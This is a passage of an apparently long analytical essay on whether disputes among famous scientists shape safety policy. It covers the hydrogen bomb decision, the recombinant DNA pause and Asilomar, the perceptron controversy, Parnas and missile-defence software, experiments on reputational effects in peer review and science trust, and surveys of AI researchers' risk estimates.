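times the area. DuBridge thought that against any realistic target thirty atomic bombs would do as well. Each Super would use up material and reactor time that could otherwise make eight atomic bombs. Thirty divided by eight is nearly four, and after allowing for other costs he judged the Super two to three times cheaper for the area destroyed. He didn't think this was enough to justify a weapon whose only use was to annihilate large cities.

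On 9 November the five commissioners voted three to two against the Super. Their memorandum to Truman, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), reported that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project" and that equally distinguished people opposed it. Henry Smyth, a physicist who voted against it, was more modest than most of the other scientists and told Truman that he was keenly aware of his "lack of special competence" on the military and diplomatic questions.

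Truman asked three officials for a recommendation. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, opposed the bomb, and Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, wanted it. That left the choice to Dean Acheson, the secretary of state. Acheson was a friend of Oppenheimer's and heard him out, but couldn't see how anyone would persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in a paper that it would be intolerable for only the Soviets to have the weapon, and Truman thought the paper made a lot of sense. On 31 January the three officials recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. He announced only that work would continue, and in March secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

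Galison and Bernstein conclude that neither side's scientists swayed Truman or Acheson, and they call the decision "virtually inevitable". The best alternative explanation is competition with the Soviet Union and pressure from Congress. The timing supports this, since hardly anyone worked on the Super between 1947 and the Soviet test, even though Teller had wanted it for years. The public also backed Truman, by 73% to 18% in a poll taken around the time of the announcement.

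"Inevitable" may still be too strong a word. Acheson objected to disarming by example, which the committee's majority proposed. His objection applied much less to the conditional pledge that Fermi and Rabi suggested, and about half the people in the same poll wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviets first. A committee united behind the pledge might have had a better chance of prevailing, though probably not a good one.

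Scientists had more influence over whether the question came up. Galison and Bernstein find that the first push for the Super came from scientists rather than from industry or the armed forces. According to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *Ken Young and Warner Schilling Published in New Book Super Bomb*, Young and Schilling put more weight on the distinct interests behind the conflict, drawing on interviews with more than sixty people involved. The two accounts are compatible, since Lawrence and Alvarez could alarm a senator quickly because he already wanted a larger weapons programme.

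In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design for the hydrogen bomb that looked workable, and most of the remaining opposition faded. Fermi, Rabi and Hans Bethe, who had all opposed the bomb, worked on it at least part of the time.

In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and the following spring a three-man board held a hearing. Teller testified that Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better and trusted more, according to Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. The board voted two to one against restoring the clearance. The dissenter, Ward Evans, wrote that Oppenheimer "did not hinder the development of the H-bomb", according to Time's *The Atom*.

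The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) upheld the decision, citing "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character and his friendships with communists. It said it had given no weight to his 1949 opinions. But one of its six examples of bad character came from the October 1949 meeting. Oppenheimer had called the committee "surprisingly unanimous" and had left out of his report a letter in which Glenn Seaborg, the absent member, leaned towards building the Super.

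The 1950 decision came four years before Oppenheimer's hearing, so the hearing can't have caused it. The worst of the personal quarrel followed from that decision. The hearing did remove Oppenheimer from later decisions, but it is much harder to show that his participation would have changed any of them.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which was easy to grow and better understood than perhaps any other species, according to Invention and Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread.

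The biologists Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll raised the alarm in a letter to the journal *Science* in September 1973. The following June, Hans Kornberg, a biochemist at the University of Leicester, wrote to Paul Berg at Stanford that their letter had impressed him so much that he had brought it to two committees (Kornberg 1974).

By then Berg was leading a group for the US National Academy of Sciences. In July 1974 he, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped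 invent the technique, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA.

Many scientists protested, but the recombinant DNA moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, so it is safer to say that no one is known to have broken it.

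In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers and journalists. According to the meeting's published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), their main concern was whether the pause should end. Watson had changed his mind and wanted to resume work without special rules. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that any recommendations would become law. The lawyers explained how much a biologist might have to pay if an experiment made someone ill, which seems to have focused the scientists' attention.

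The meeting agreed to end the pause for most experiments and match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments would stay off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines with four levels of laboratory security. Scientists who broke them could lose their grants. Less than two years after a journal published the request for a pause, safety rules had become a condition of most American biologists' funding, and biologists were carrying them out.

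Several things made this pause easier to keep than most. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and their leaders knew one another. Nearly all depended on public money, so a scientist who ignored the request risked offending the people who judged grant applications. The scientists who could have advanced the work fastest had signed the letter. The pause covered only some experiments and was set to end at a conference, which took place about seven months later. The technique had no practical application yet, so the pause delayed no products.

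The best rival explanation is that the scientists restrained themselves more out of fear that Congress or the courts might otherwise do it for them than out of trust in their leaders. This probably explains much of what happened at Asilomar, where participants adopted rules even though several leaders openly disagreed, but less of what happened in the summer of 1974, when politicians had barely noticed the subject.

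The restraint weakened once money was at stake. The NIH guidelines didn't bind private companies, and Boyer co-founded one, Genentech, in 1976. The next year a university team in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. The pause letter of March 2023 cited Asilomar, but it was addressed to companies that already had products, investors and rivals.

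Critics have complained ever since about the organisers' narrow agenda, which covered laboratory accidents but hardly touched on biological weapons, the genetic alteration of human beings or who would own the results. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the scientists were making public policy in private. The historian Susan Wright has argued that defining the problem as containment let biologists keep control of it, because they were the experts on containment. Berg replied that time was short, that the other uses were still speculative and that safety was the pressing question. He had a point about time, but limiting the agenda also made agreement much easier, because a meeting that tried to settle the ethics of altering human beings would probably have ended without any rules.

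### The perceptron

Famous experts in AI also had an early dispute, over which research to fund rather than over danger. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the perceptron with US Navy funding. Newspapers reported that the Navy expected it one day to walk, talk and be conscious. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thought such claims absurd, and in 1969 they published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what the machines couldn't do.

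A basic perceptron with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold *θ*:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*

It learns by adjusting the weights after each mistake. Suppose it must answer "yes" when exactly one input is on (equal to 1) and "no" when both or neither are. That requires four things:

- neither on: 0 ≤ *θ*
- only the first on: *w*₁ > *θ*
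- only the second on: *w*₂ > *θ*
- both on: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*

The second and third conditions together make *w*₁ + *w*₂ greater than 2*θ*. Since *θ* isn't negative, *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than *θ*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights meet all the conditions, so training can't find any that work. Minsky and Papert proved much more general results of this sort, including one about telling whether a figure is all in one piece.

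An extra layer solves the two-input case. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and a third turns on only when the first is on and the second is off. Researchers knew this in 1969 but had no good way to train several layers at once. Minsky and Papert guessed that networks with more layers would prove "sterile" too, and presented this as an intuitive judgement rather than a theorem.

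Many people came to believe that the book had proved neural networks a dead end. In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, the sociologist Olazaran (1996) argues that the proofs left room for several interpretations. The most damaging one became official because a rival approach, symbolic AI, was establishing itself at the time. Symbolic AI programs follow explicit rules, and the researchers who wrote them, including Minsky, were gaining control of the field's money and positions. In the terms of controversy studies, people credited the closure to sound argument, though it owed much to institutions.

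Papert partly conceded the point in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert site. He writes that he is not a "neutral observer" and admits that there was some hostility behind the book and that he had thought neural networks were wasting money and effort. He also mocks the standard history as a fairy tale in which he has a part.

The main rival explanation is that neural networks didn't work well enough to deserve support. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a network needs many units and connections working in parallel, which would have taken an unaffordable amount of silicon, whereas an ordinary computer saves silicon by reusing the same small processor. Several groups had also given up on neural networks before Minsky and Papert's book appeared. Both points suggest that the field would have shrunk even without the book.

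But poor hardware can't explain why people thought the matter had been proved. Researchers who believe in an impossibility proof won't try again when computers improve, as they would if they blamed only the hardware. The dispute may therefore have done more to prolong neural networks' unpopularity than to cause it.

The controversy reopened in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. It works backwards from an error in the output to find how much each weight contributed, then adjusts all the weights. Olazaran notes that the field rewrote its official history after the revival. He takes this as further evidence that the 1969 proofs had always been open to more than one interpretation, since the theorems were still true in 1986.

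### Missile-defence software

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, officially called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and soon nicknamed "Star Wars". Satellites and ground stations would spot thousands of warheads, tell them apart from decoys and shoot them down within minutes, a task only computers could coordinate.

The Pentagon appointed nine scientists, at $1,000 a day, to advise on computing for its antimissile program. One of them, David Parnas, was a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada and a consultant to the US Navy. He resigned on 28 June 1985 with 17 pages of memoranda arguing that nobody could ever make the software trustworthy (*Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, The New York Times, 1985).

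Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, insisted that his conclusions did not rest on politics. He had worked on military software for years and didn't object to it in general. He argued that large programs become reliable through use, as people run them, find faults and repair them. The missile shield's first real use would be a nuclear war, which would be too short for repairs. Its designers couldn't test it realistically beforehand either, because they didn't know what weapons and tricks the enemy would use. Software also fails with little warning, since one wrong character can bring down a whole system, whereas a bridge slightly weaker than planned will usually still stand.

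Supporters answered that engineers had built other huge systems, such as the space shuttle's software. Bowyer (2002), who uses the dispute to teach computing ethics, gives the reply that controllers can delay a shuttle launch if the computers or the weather aren't right, while an enemy chooses when to attack and tries to confuse the sensors.

The resignation exposed a wider split among computer scientists, according to a report in *Science* quoted in *Statement on SDI* (1985). Some defenders of the programme accused its critics of speaking beyond their competence in order to help the campaign against it. This boundary-work was harder to use against Parnas than against most critics, because he was a leading authority on software design and had given up a well-paid post. In December he told a congressional committee that "we cannot trust it" (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*).

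The rest of the panel, the Eastport Study Group, disagreed with Parnas. Its *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) concluded that engineers could build the computers and software with technology they could develop in the next several years. But the group criticised the Pentagon's contractors for designing the weapons first and leaving the software until last. It wanted a looser system whose parts could fight largely on their own, so that engineers could test them separately and one failure wouldn't spread. This conceded something to Parnas, because it meant that the tightly coordinated designs then on offer were unsound. Parnas replied that the parts would still have to share information and that testing each one separately couldn't show how they would behave together in battle.

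Much of the disagreement was over what it meant for a missile shield to work. Reagan had spoken of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Stopping 99% of an attack with 10,000 warheads would be a remarkable feat of engineering, but the 100 that got through would be enough to destroy most large cities. An engineer could therefore agree with the Eastport group about what could be built and with Parnas about whether anyone should rely on it.

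Parnas at least got a hearing, which computing experts had struggled to do before. In *Arguments that Count* (2013), the historian Rebecca Slayton compares how physicists and computer scientists advised the US government on missile defence from the 1950s onwards. Physicists were established advisers with accepted ways of quantifying problems, such as calculating the energy a beam would need to destroy a missile. When some computer professionals warned in the late 1960s that the software for an earlier missile-defence system would fail, they could draw on experience but had few recognised methods for turning it into an argument. Officials tended to treat programming as a detail to settle later. By 1985 software engineering, which Parnas had helped to create, was a discipline with its own principles and journals. In 1988 Congress's technology advisers warned of a significant chance that the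 software would fail catastrophically in its first real battle.

Slayton's explanation implies that even a famous computer scientist might have failed to persuade officials in 1969, because they had not yet learned to count a computer scientist's knowledge as evidence. AI safety researchers may have a similar difficulty when they warn about systems that don't exist yet, since they have fewer agreed methods of measurement than a physicist assessing a laser.

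Neither side got what it wanted, because the government kept paying for research but never built Reagan's shield. The Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993. Parnas gave officials a respectable reason for doubt, but any one of several other factors could have stopped the programme without him. The shield would have been enormously expensive, a panel of physicists found in 1987 that the beam weapons needed at least another decade of research, and then the Soviet Union collapsed.

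### What case histories can't settle

Historians can establish the order of events and trace how an argument reached someone with power. Truman's decision came before the security hearing, so the hearing can't have caused it, and Kornberg's letter shows how a warning was passed on. But these findings are only as reliable as the records, and people in a dispute have reasons to edit them.

Galison and Bernstein warn against describing the hydrogen bomb dispute as a fight between two fixed camps. Many writers did so because they relied on transcripts of the 1954 hearing, where witnesses were for or against Oppenheimer. Earlier documents show people changing sides repeatedly. Fermi recommended work on the hydrogen bomb in 1944, opposed it in 1945, urged it again from 1947, and turned against it in October 1949. Participants also changed their accounts of the dispute afterward. Alvarez testified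 in 1954 that Oppenheimer had been lukewarm about the bomb before the committee met, but told Galison in 1988 that he had expected Oppenheimer to be a strong supporter. Lilienthal cut the words "on moral grounds" from Conant's objection when he published his diary.

The DNA pause combined few laboratories, public funding and leaders who agreed. Even with perfect records, historians couldn't tell from this case alone which of these mattered most, or whether two of the three would have been enough. They would need to compare it with cases that had different combinations, and there have been very few voluntary pauses.

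Case histories also can't show how often disputes change policy, because historians don't pick their cases at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials consider 200 safety proposals and famous scientists quarrel over 100 of them. Officials reject half of each group, so the quarrels make no difference. Historians then write about 40 of the disputed proposals that were rejected, because a defeated scientist makes a good story, and 10 that were accepted. They also study 10 undisputed proposals, half of them rejected. Across these 60 studies, officials rejected 80% of the disputed proposals but only 50% of the undisputed ones, so a reader could wrongly conclude that quarrels made rejection more likely.

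Disputes settled privately are easy to miss. In 1971 Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria when another biologist, Robert Pollack, called him to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. No committee met and no newspaper covered it, yet the proposal was adopted faster than any other in this history. We know about it only because Berg later became famous for the letter. To estimate how often disputes matter, a researcher would have to list proposals before knowing whether they were adopted, include those that drew little attention, and follow them all.

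## Experiments and statistics on the effect of a famous name

Experimenters can give two groups of people the same document under different names and compare the groups' verdicts, whereas the events of autumn 1949 can't be repeated with an unknown physicist in Oppenheimer's place. They can also vary how far the experts seem to agree. Economists have done something similar with publication records, comparing research fields that lost a leading figure with similar fields that didn't. These studies measure credibility, though most of them are about science or the environment rather than AI.

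### One paper under a laureate's name and a novice's

Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) turned the paper's submission to a journal into an experiment, reported in *Nobel and novice*. The editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's and some saw no name. The paper was not online, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

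In the main comparison the invitation left out the author's name, so the name couldn't affect who agreed to review. The 313 reviewers in this comparison recommended the following:

| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers | Reject | Accept, or accept after minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (novice) | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith (laureate) | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

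Compared with the anonymous version, Inoua's name raised the rejection rate by 17.2 percentage points and Smith's lowered it by 25.6, a gap of 42.8 points between the two names. With about 100 reviewers in each group, the first two figures have a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The laureate's advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A gap like this grows when several people have to agree. Suppose an editor goes ahead with a paper only if neither of two independent reviewers rejects it. The paper would pass 12% of the time under Inoua's name (0.346 × 0.346) and 60% of the time under Smith's (0.774 × 0.774).

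These reviewers had less reason than most people to rely on reputation, because they had the paper in front of them and their job was to check it. They even rated its conclusions as better supported by the same data when they saw Smith's name. They were probably not trying to flatter Smith, since he would never learn who had reviewed him. Huber and colleagues think the reviewers showed a halo effect, assuming that his new work was good because his earlier work was.

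The evidence that Inoua's name hurt the paper is weaker than the evidence that Smith's name helped it. In another part of the experiment, the invitation to review named Inoua, and the people who still agreed to review were more lenient. Under those conditions, which are closer to how many journals work, his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. Some reviewers may also have reacted to Inoua's name because it seemed foreign rather than because it was unknown. Comparing Smith's name with no name avoids that problem, but the result still comes from one paper, one laureate and one field.

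The evidence from computer science, where most AI researchers publish, is weaker. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles from 71 leading computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference accounted for a smaller share of papers at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names, even after adjusting for the conference's size, age and reputation. But conferences choose their own reviewing rules, so those that hide names may differ in other ways that help newcomers.

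### What happens to a field when its star dies

A famous scientist might also affect which ideas other researchers try. To find out, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research. The title refers to physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth becomes accepted because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it.

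The economists first had to decide what counted as a star's field. They took each paper a star had published as head of a laboratory in the five years before death, and used a program that finds articles on similar topics. Each resulting cluster was a subfield, and the dead scientists had 3,076 of them. Next they matched these with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive, choosing papers from the same journal and year with similar numbers of authors and citations. The estimated effect of a death is then:

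(change in the dead stars' subfields) − (change in the living stars' subfields)

The subtraction matters because subfields tend to grow and then fade whether or not anyone dies.

After a death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. After five years, their gain had fully made up for the co-authors' loss. Judged by citations, the extra papers were also unusually good. The number among the most cited 1% of all biomedical articles rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers didn't rise.

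Most of the newcomers came from other subfields and weren't the star's old competitors. They worked on the same central questions, but drew on more recent ideas and less on the star's own work. They seldom overturned what people in the subfield believed.

Few of the stars held formal roles that would have let them block outsiders' grants or papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they didn't want to challenge such a prominent scientist. In support of this, outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, and by about 4%, which could be chance, after the death of a less cited one. Outsiders also seem to have entered less where the star's surviving co-authors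 sat on grant panels. These comparisons are less secure than the main result, because subfields with very famous stars may differ in other ways too.

A prominent person can narrow a field without rejecting anyone's paper or grant application. This influence is subtler than the control over money and posts that Olazaran stressed in the perceptron dispute. It is very hard to see in a single case, because there is no rejection letter for a project that nobody started.

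The newcomers published more in the dead star's subfield but less elsewhere, so their total output didn't rise. The finding therefore doesn't show that stars are bad for science. In a 2015 version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". They are more cautious in the published version, where they acknowledge that a strong leader may help a young field by getting people to share methods, and they draw no policy conclusion.

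The result from Azoulay and colleagues may not carry over to AI. They expect insiders to take over more often where research needs costly equipment, and they leave open whether the result holds in industrial research. Developing frontier models is industrial research that needs such equipment. The study is a better guide to academic work on AI safety, where a newcomer needs less money and can be discouraged by a famous person's opinion.

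### A little dissent, and an endorsement

Visible disagreement among experts may be enough to reduce support for a safety proposal, even if its opponents don't win the scientific argument. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, tested this on 1,000 Americans by varying how confident scientists appeared to be about an environmental problem. Even a small minority of sceptics lowered support for action. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, which suggests that people assume experts agree until someone tells them otherwise. The effect did not vary with education, income or similar characteristics.

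Aklin and Urpelainen conclude that a stronger consensus won't raise support unless the sceptics fall almost silent, which is probably too pessimistic as a general rule. *The Gateway Belief Model*, an experiment on 6,301 Americans, found that a message about scientific consensus changed how much agreement people perceived. That change went with changes in their own attitudes, which in turn predicted support for public action. Both results can be right if people differ in how much agreement they assume at the start. Someone who has never heard of a problem may assume that scientists agree about it, so news of dissent can only lower support, while news of consensus can raise support in someone who already believes that scientists are badly split. The experiment's evidence is weaker for the later links than for the first, because the researchers assigned the messages at random but couldn't assign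 people their attitudes.

If expert disagreement affects AI proposals the same way, the sceptics have an advantage, because LeCun need only persuade the public that serious scientists doubt Hinton and Bengio, not that the two are wrong. But AI experts have argued in public for years, which may already have weakened support for proposals, so another dispute might reduce it only slightly. The effect also depends on what the experts dispute. The environmental sceptics questioned whether there was a problem at all, whereas AI scientists who disagree about extinction may still agree on a testing law. Their dispute might therefore hurt such a law less than it would hurt a pause.

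Scientists can also lose credibility by taking sides. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. The following summer, Zhang ran an experiment on 4,260 Americans, reported in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Half read about the endorsement and half about the journal's new visual design.

Among Donald Trump's supporters, news of the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations, a very large effect for a short message, and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Among Biden's supporters, trust in its knowledge rose by only 0.11, and trust in its impartiality did not measurably change. There was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the two candidates, though that was presumably its purpose.

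The loss of trust also changed what people did. Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus. Of the Trump supporters who hadn't read about the endorsement, 37.1% asked for the article from *Nature*. Of those who had, about 23% did, a drop of 14.2 points. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, but by much less (0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations). Trust in the journal fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who hadn't expected any endorsement as among those who were sure there had been one. This suggests that people were learning something new about *Nature* rather than getting annoyed at a reminder.

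Backing a candidate is different from backing a policy. Zhang mentions an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. This suggests Hinton can call for independent evaluators without much risk to his credibility. The distinction is less clear when he briefs senators at Bernie Sanders's invitation, because people who dislike Sanders may treat the briefing as an endorsement.

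### Experiments about AI

Critics of the focus on extinction say it draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none.

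Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms than the control group did. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

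One result supported the critics, but it was probably due to chance. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe expected present harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). After a correction for this, the result just missed the threshold for significance. The larger third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance too.

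This is good evidence against the idea that more fear of extinction must mean less concern about bias. But the critics' more serious complaint is about institutions. A minister who hires ten people to study catastrophic risk may have no money left for anyone to study bias, however worried voters are about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

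Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms, since attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside such talk. Their evidence is reassuring but not conclusive, because interest in all AI topics has risen since ChatGPT, and present harms might have received still more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

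Whereas Hoes and Gilardi varied what a story was about, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, varied the stated author of a message. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as importing cheaper drugs or letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that a human policy expert had written it, some that an expert AI model had, and some got no label.

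The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The source labels made no significant difference, even though most people believed them. Crediting a human expert rather than nobody added about one point by the study's estimate, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Differences in design may explain why this result differs from that of the Nobel experiment, where a name made an enormous difference. The Nobel experiment named Vernon Smith, whom many finance researchers admire, while Gallegos and colleagues used the generic label "a policy expert". They also chose policies on which few people had firm views and gave everyone a well-argued case. The author may matter little under those two conditions, but neither is likely to hold for a pause in AI training.

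A more direct test would show people the same AI testing bill with support from Hinton, opposition from LeCun, both or neither, and separately vary the share of experts said to favour it. It would also need a group that sees an unknown engineer's name, to separate the effect of fame from that of expertise. Ordinary surveys can't replace such an experiment. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for instance, uses answers from 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether trust affects support or people trust whoever shares their view.

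### From opinions to adopted policies

All these outcomes are some way from the passage of a law. Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers and aren't lobbied, so support for a bill in an online panel is at most a rough guide to whether officials will endorse it. Endorsement by officials is itself only the second of the five stages of adoption.

If a famous name works by changing public opinion, its effect on a policy is roughly

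(effect of the name on opinion) × (effect of opinion on the decision)

If an endorsement raises public support for a bill by 6 percentage points, and each point of support raises the bill's chance of passing by 0.3 points, the endorsement raises that chance by 1.8 points. These numbers are invented, but not wildly pessimistic. If one in five bills passes without an endorsement, a researcher would need about 8,000 endorsed bills and 8,000 unendorsed ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There aren't nearly that many comparable AI safety bills. An effect of this size could decide a close vote and still be too small to detect statistically, so researchers have to trace individual cases.

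A famous scientist can also appeal directly to the person who decides rather than to the public, as Lawrence and Alvarez did with Senator McMahon. The Nobel experiment is a better guide here, since a reviewer, like a governor, reads a document with a name on it and approves or rejects it. A governor can't check the technical claims as a reviewer can, so the name might influence a governor even more.

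There are two reasons to expect a famous name to have less effect on AI policy than on peer review. First, a famous name only influences people who recognise it. More experienced researchers responded most strongly when the invitation named Smith, probably because more of them knew who he was. Second, no reviewer had to weigh one laureate against another, whereas an official deciding on an AI bill can usually find a Turing Award winner on either side.

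The experiment also covered something like discussion, the first stage of adoption. Of the researchers who answered an invitation, 30.7% agreed to review the paper when it named no author and 38.5% when it named Smith. The laureate's name therefore helped to get the paper read, but it helped more once someone was reading it. The pattern was closer to the reverse for the physicists of 1949, whose reputations helped put the hydrogen bomb on the agenda but did little to settle the decision, perhaps because Truman, unlike a reviewer with only a paper to judge, also had to consider the Soviet Union.

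## Surveys and organised debates among AI experts

When Turing Award winners disagree about an AI bill, officials could consult the rest of the field. Several teams have surveyed AI researchers, and others have brought opponents together, in private or on stage, to see whether debate changes anyone's mind.

### What researchers answer in surveys

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, where Katja Grace has run it four times. In October 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5% on most versions of the question and 10%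 on one.

About two-thirds of the same respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The typical respondent expected AI to turn out well but didn't rule out disaster, a position that seldom makes the news. These answers are now old. Grace repeated the survey in 2024, and in October 2025 she said the new results were coming soon.

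A larger survey seems to contradict hers. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked 4,260 researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and push it towards extreme promises and threats.

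A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3.4% figure for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The team counted those answers separately (4.0%), along with worries about superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and people losing power over their lives (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to 12%, more than any single category. The true share is probably a little lower, since some answers fell into several categories. Merging malicious use with misuse would produce a larger category, at about 20%. However the answers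 are sorted, most researchers' chief worry is something other than losing control of AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues also say their results support Collins's idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it. Their evidence for this is thin. They measured what researchers worry about, not how sure they are, and 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, whereas companies build the frontier models. They also did not sample the core set of researchers working on any particular question.

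Neither survey included a direct question about a pause. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is the most relevant result for policy, but it combines two proposals with very different consequences. A researcher who would accept a few months' delay for safety tests may still oppose a halt.

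### Criticism of the AI Impacts survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take AI Impacts' survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer". Some asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics noted that funders linked to effective altruism had helped pay for the survey.

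Grace answered that somebody ought to find out whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously. Her longer reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, deals mainly with the suspicion that researchers worried about AI risk were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team paid people to take part. About 15% of those invited took part, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because a question mentioned extinction. The London team got usable answers from about 4% of the people it invited. Grace also says that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders.

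Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise an alarm.

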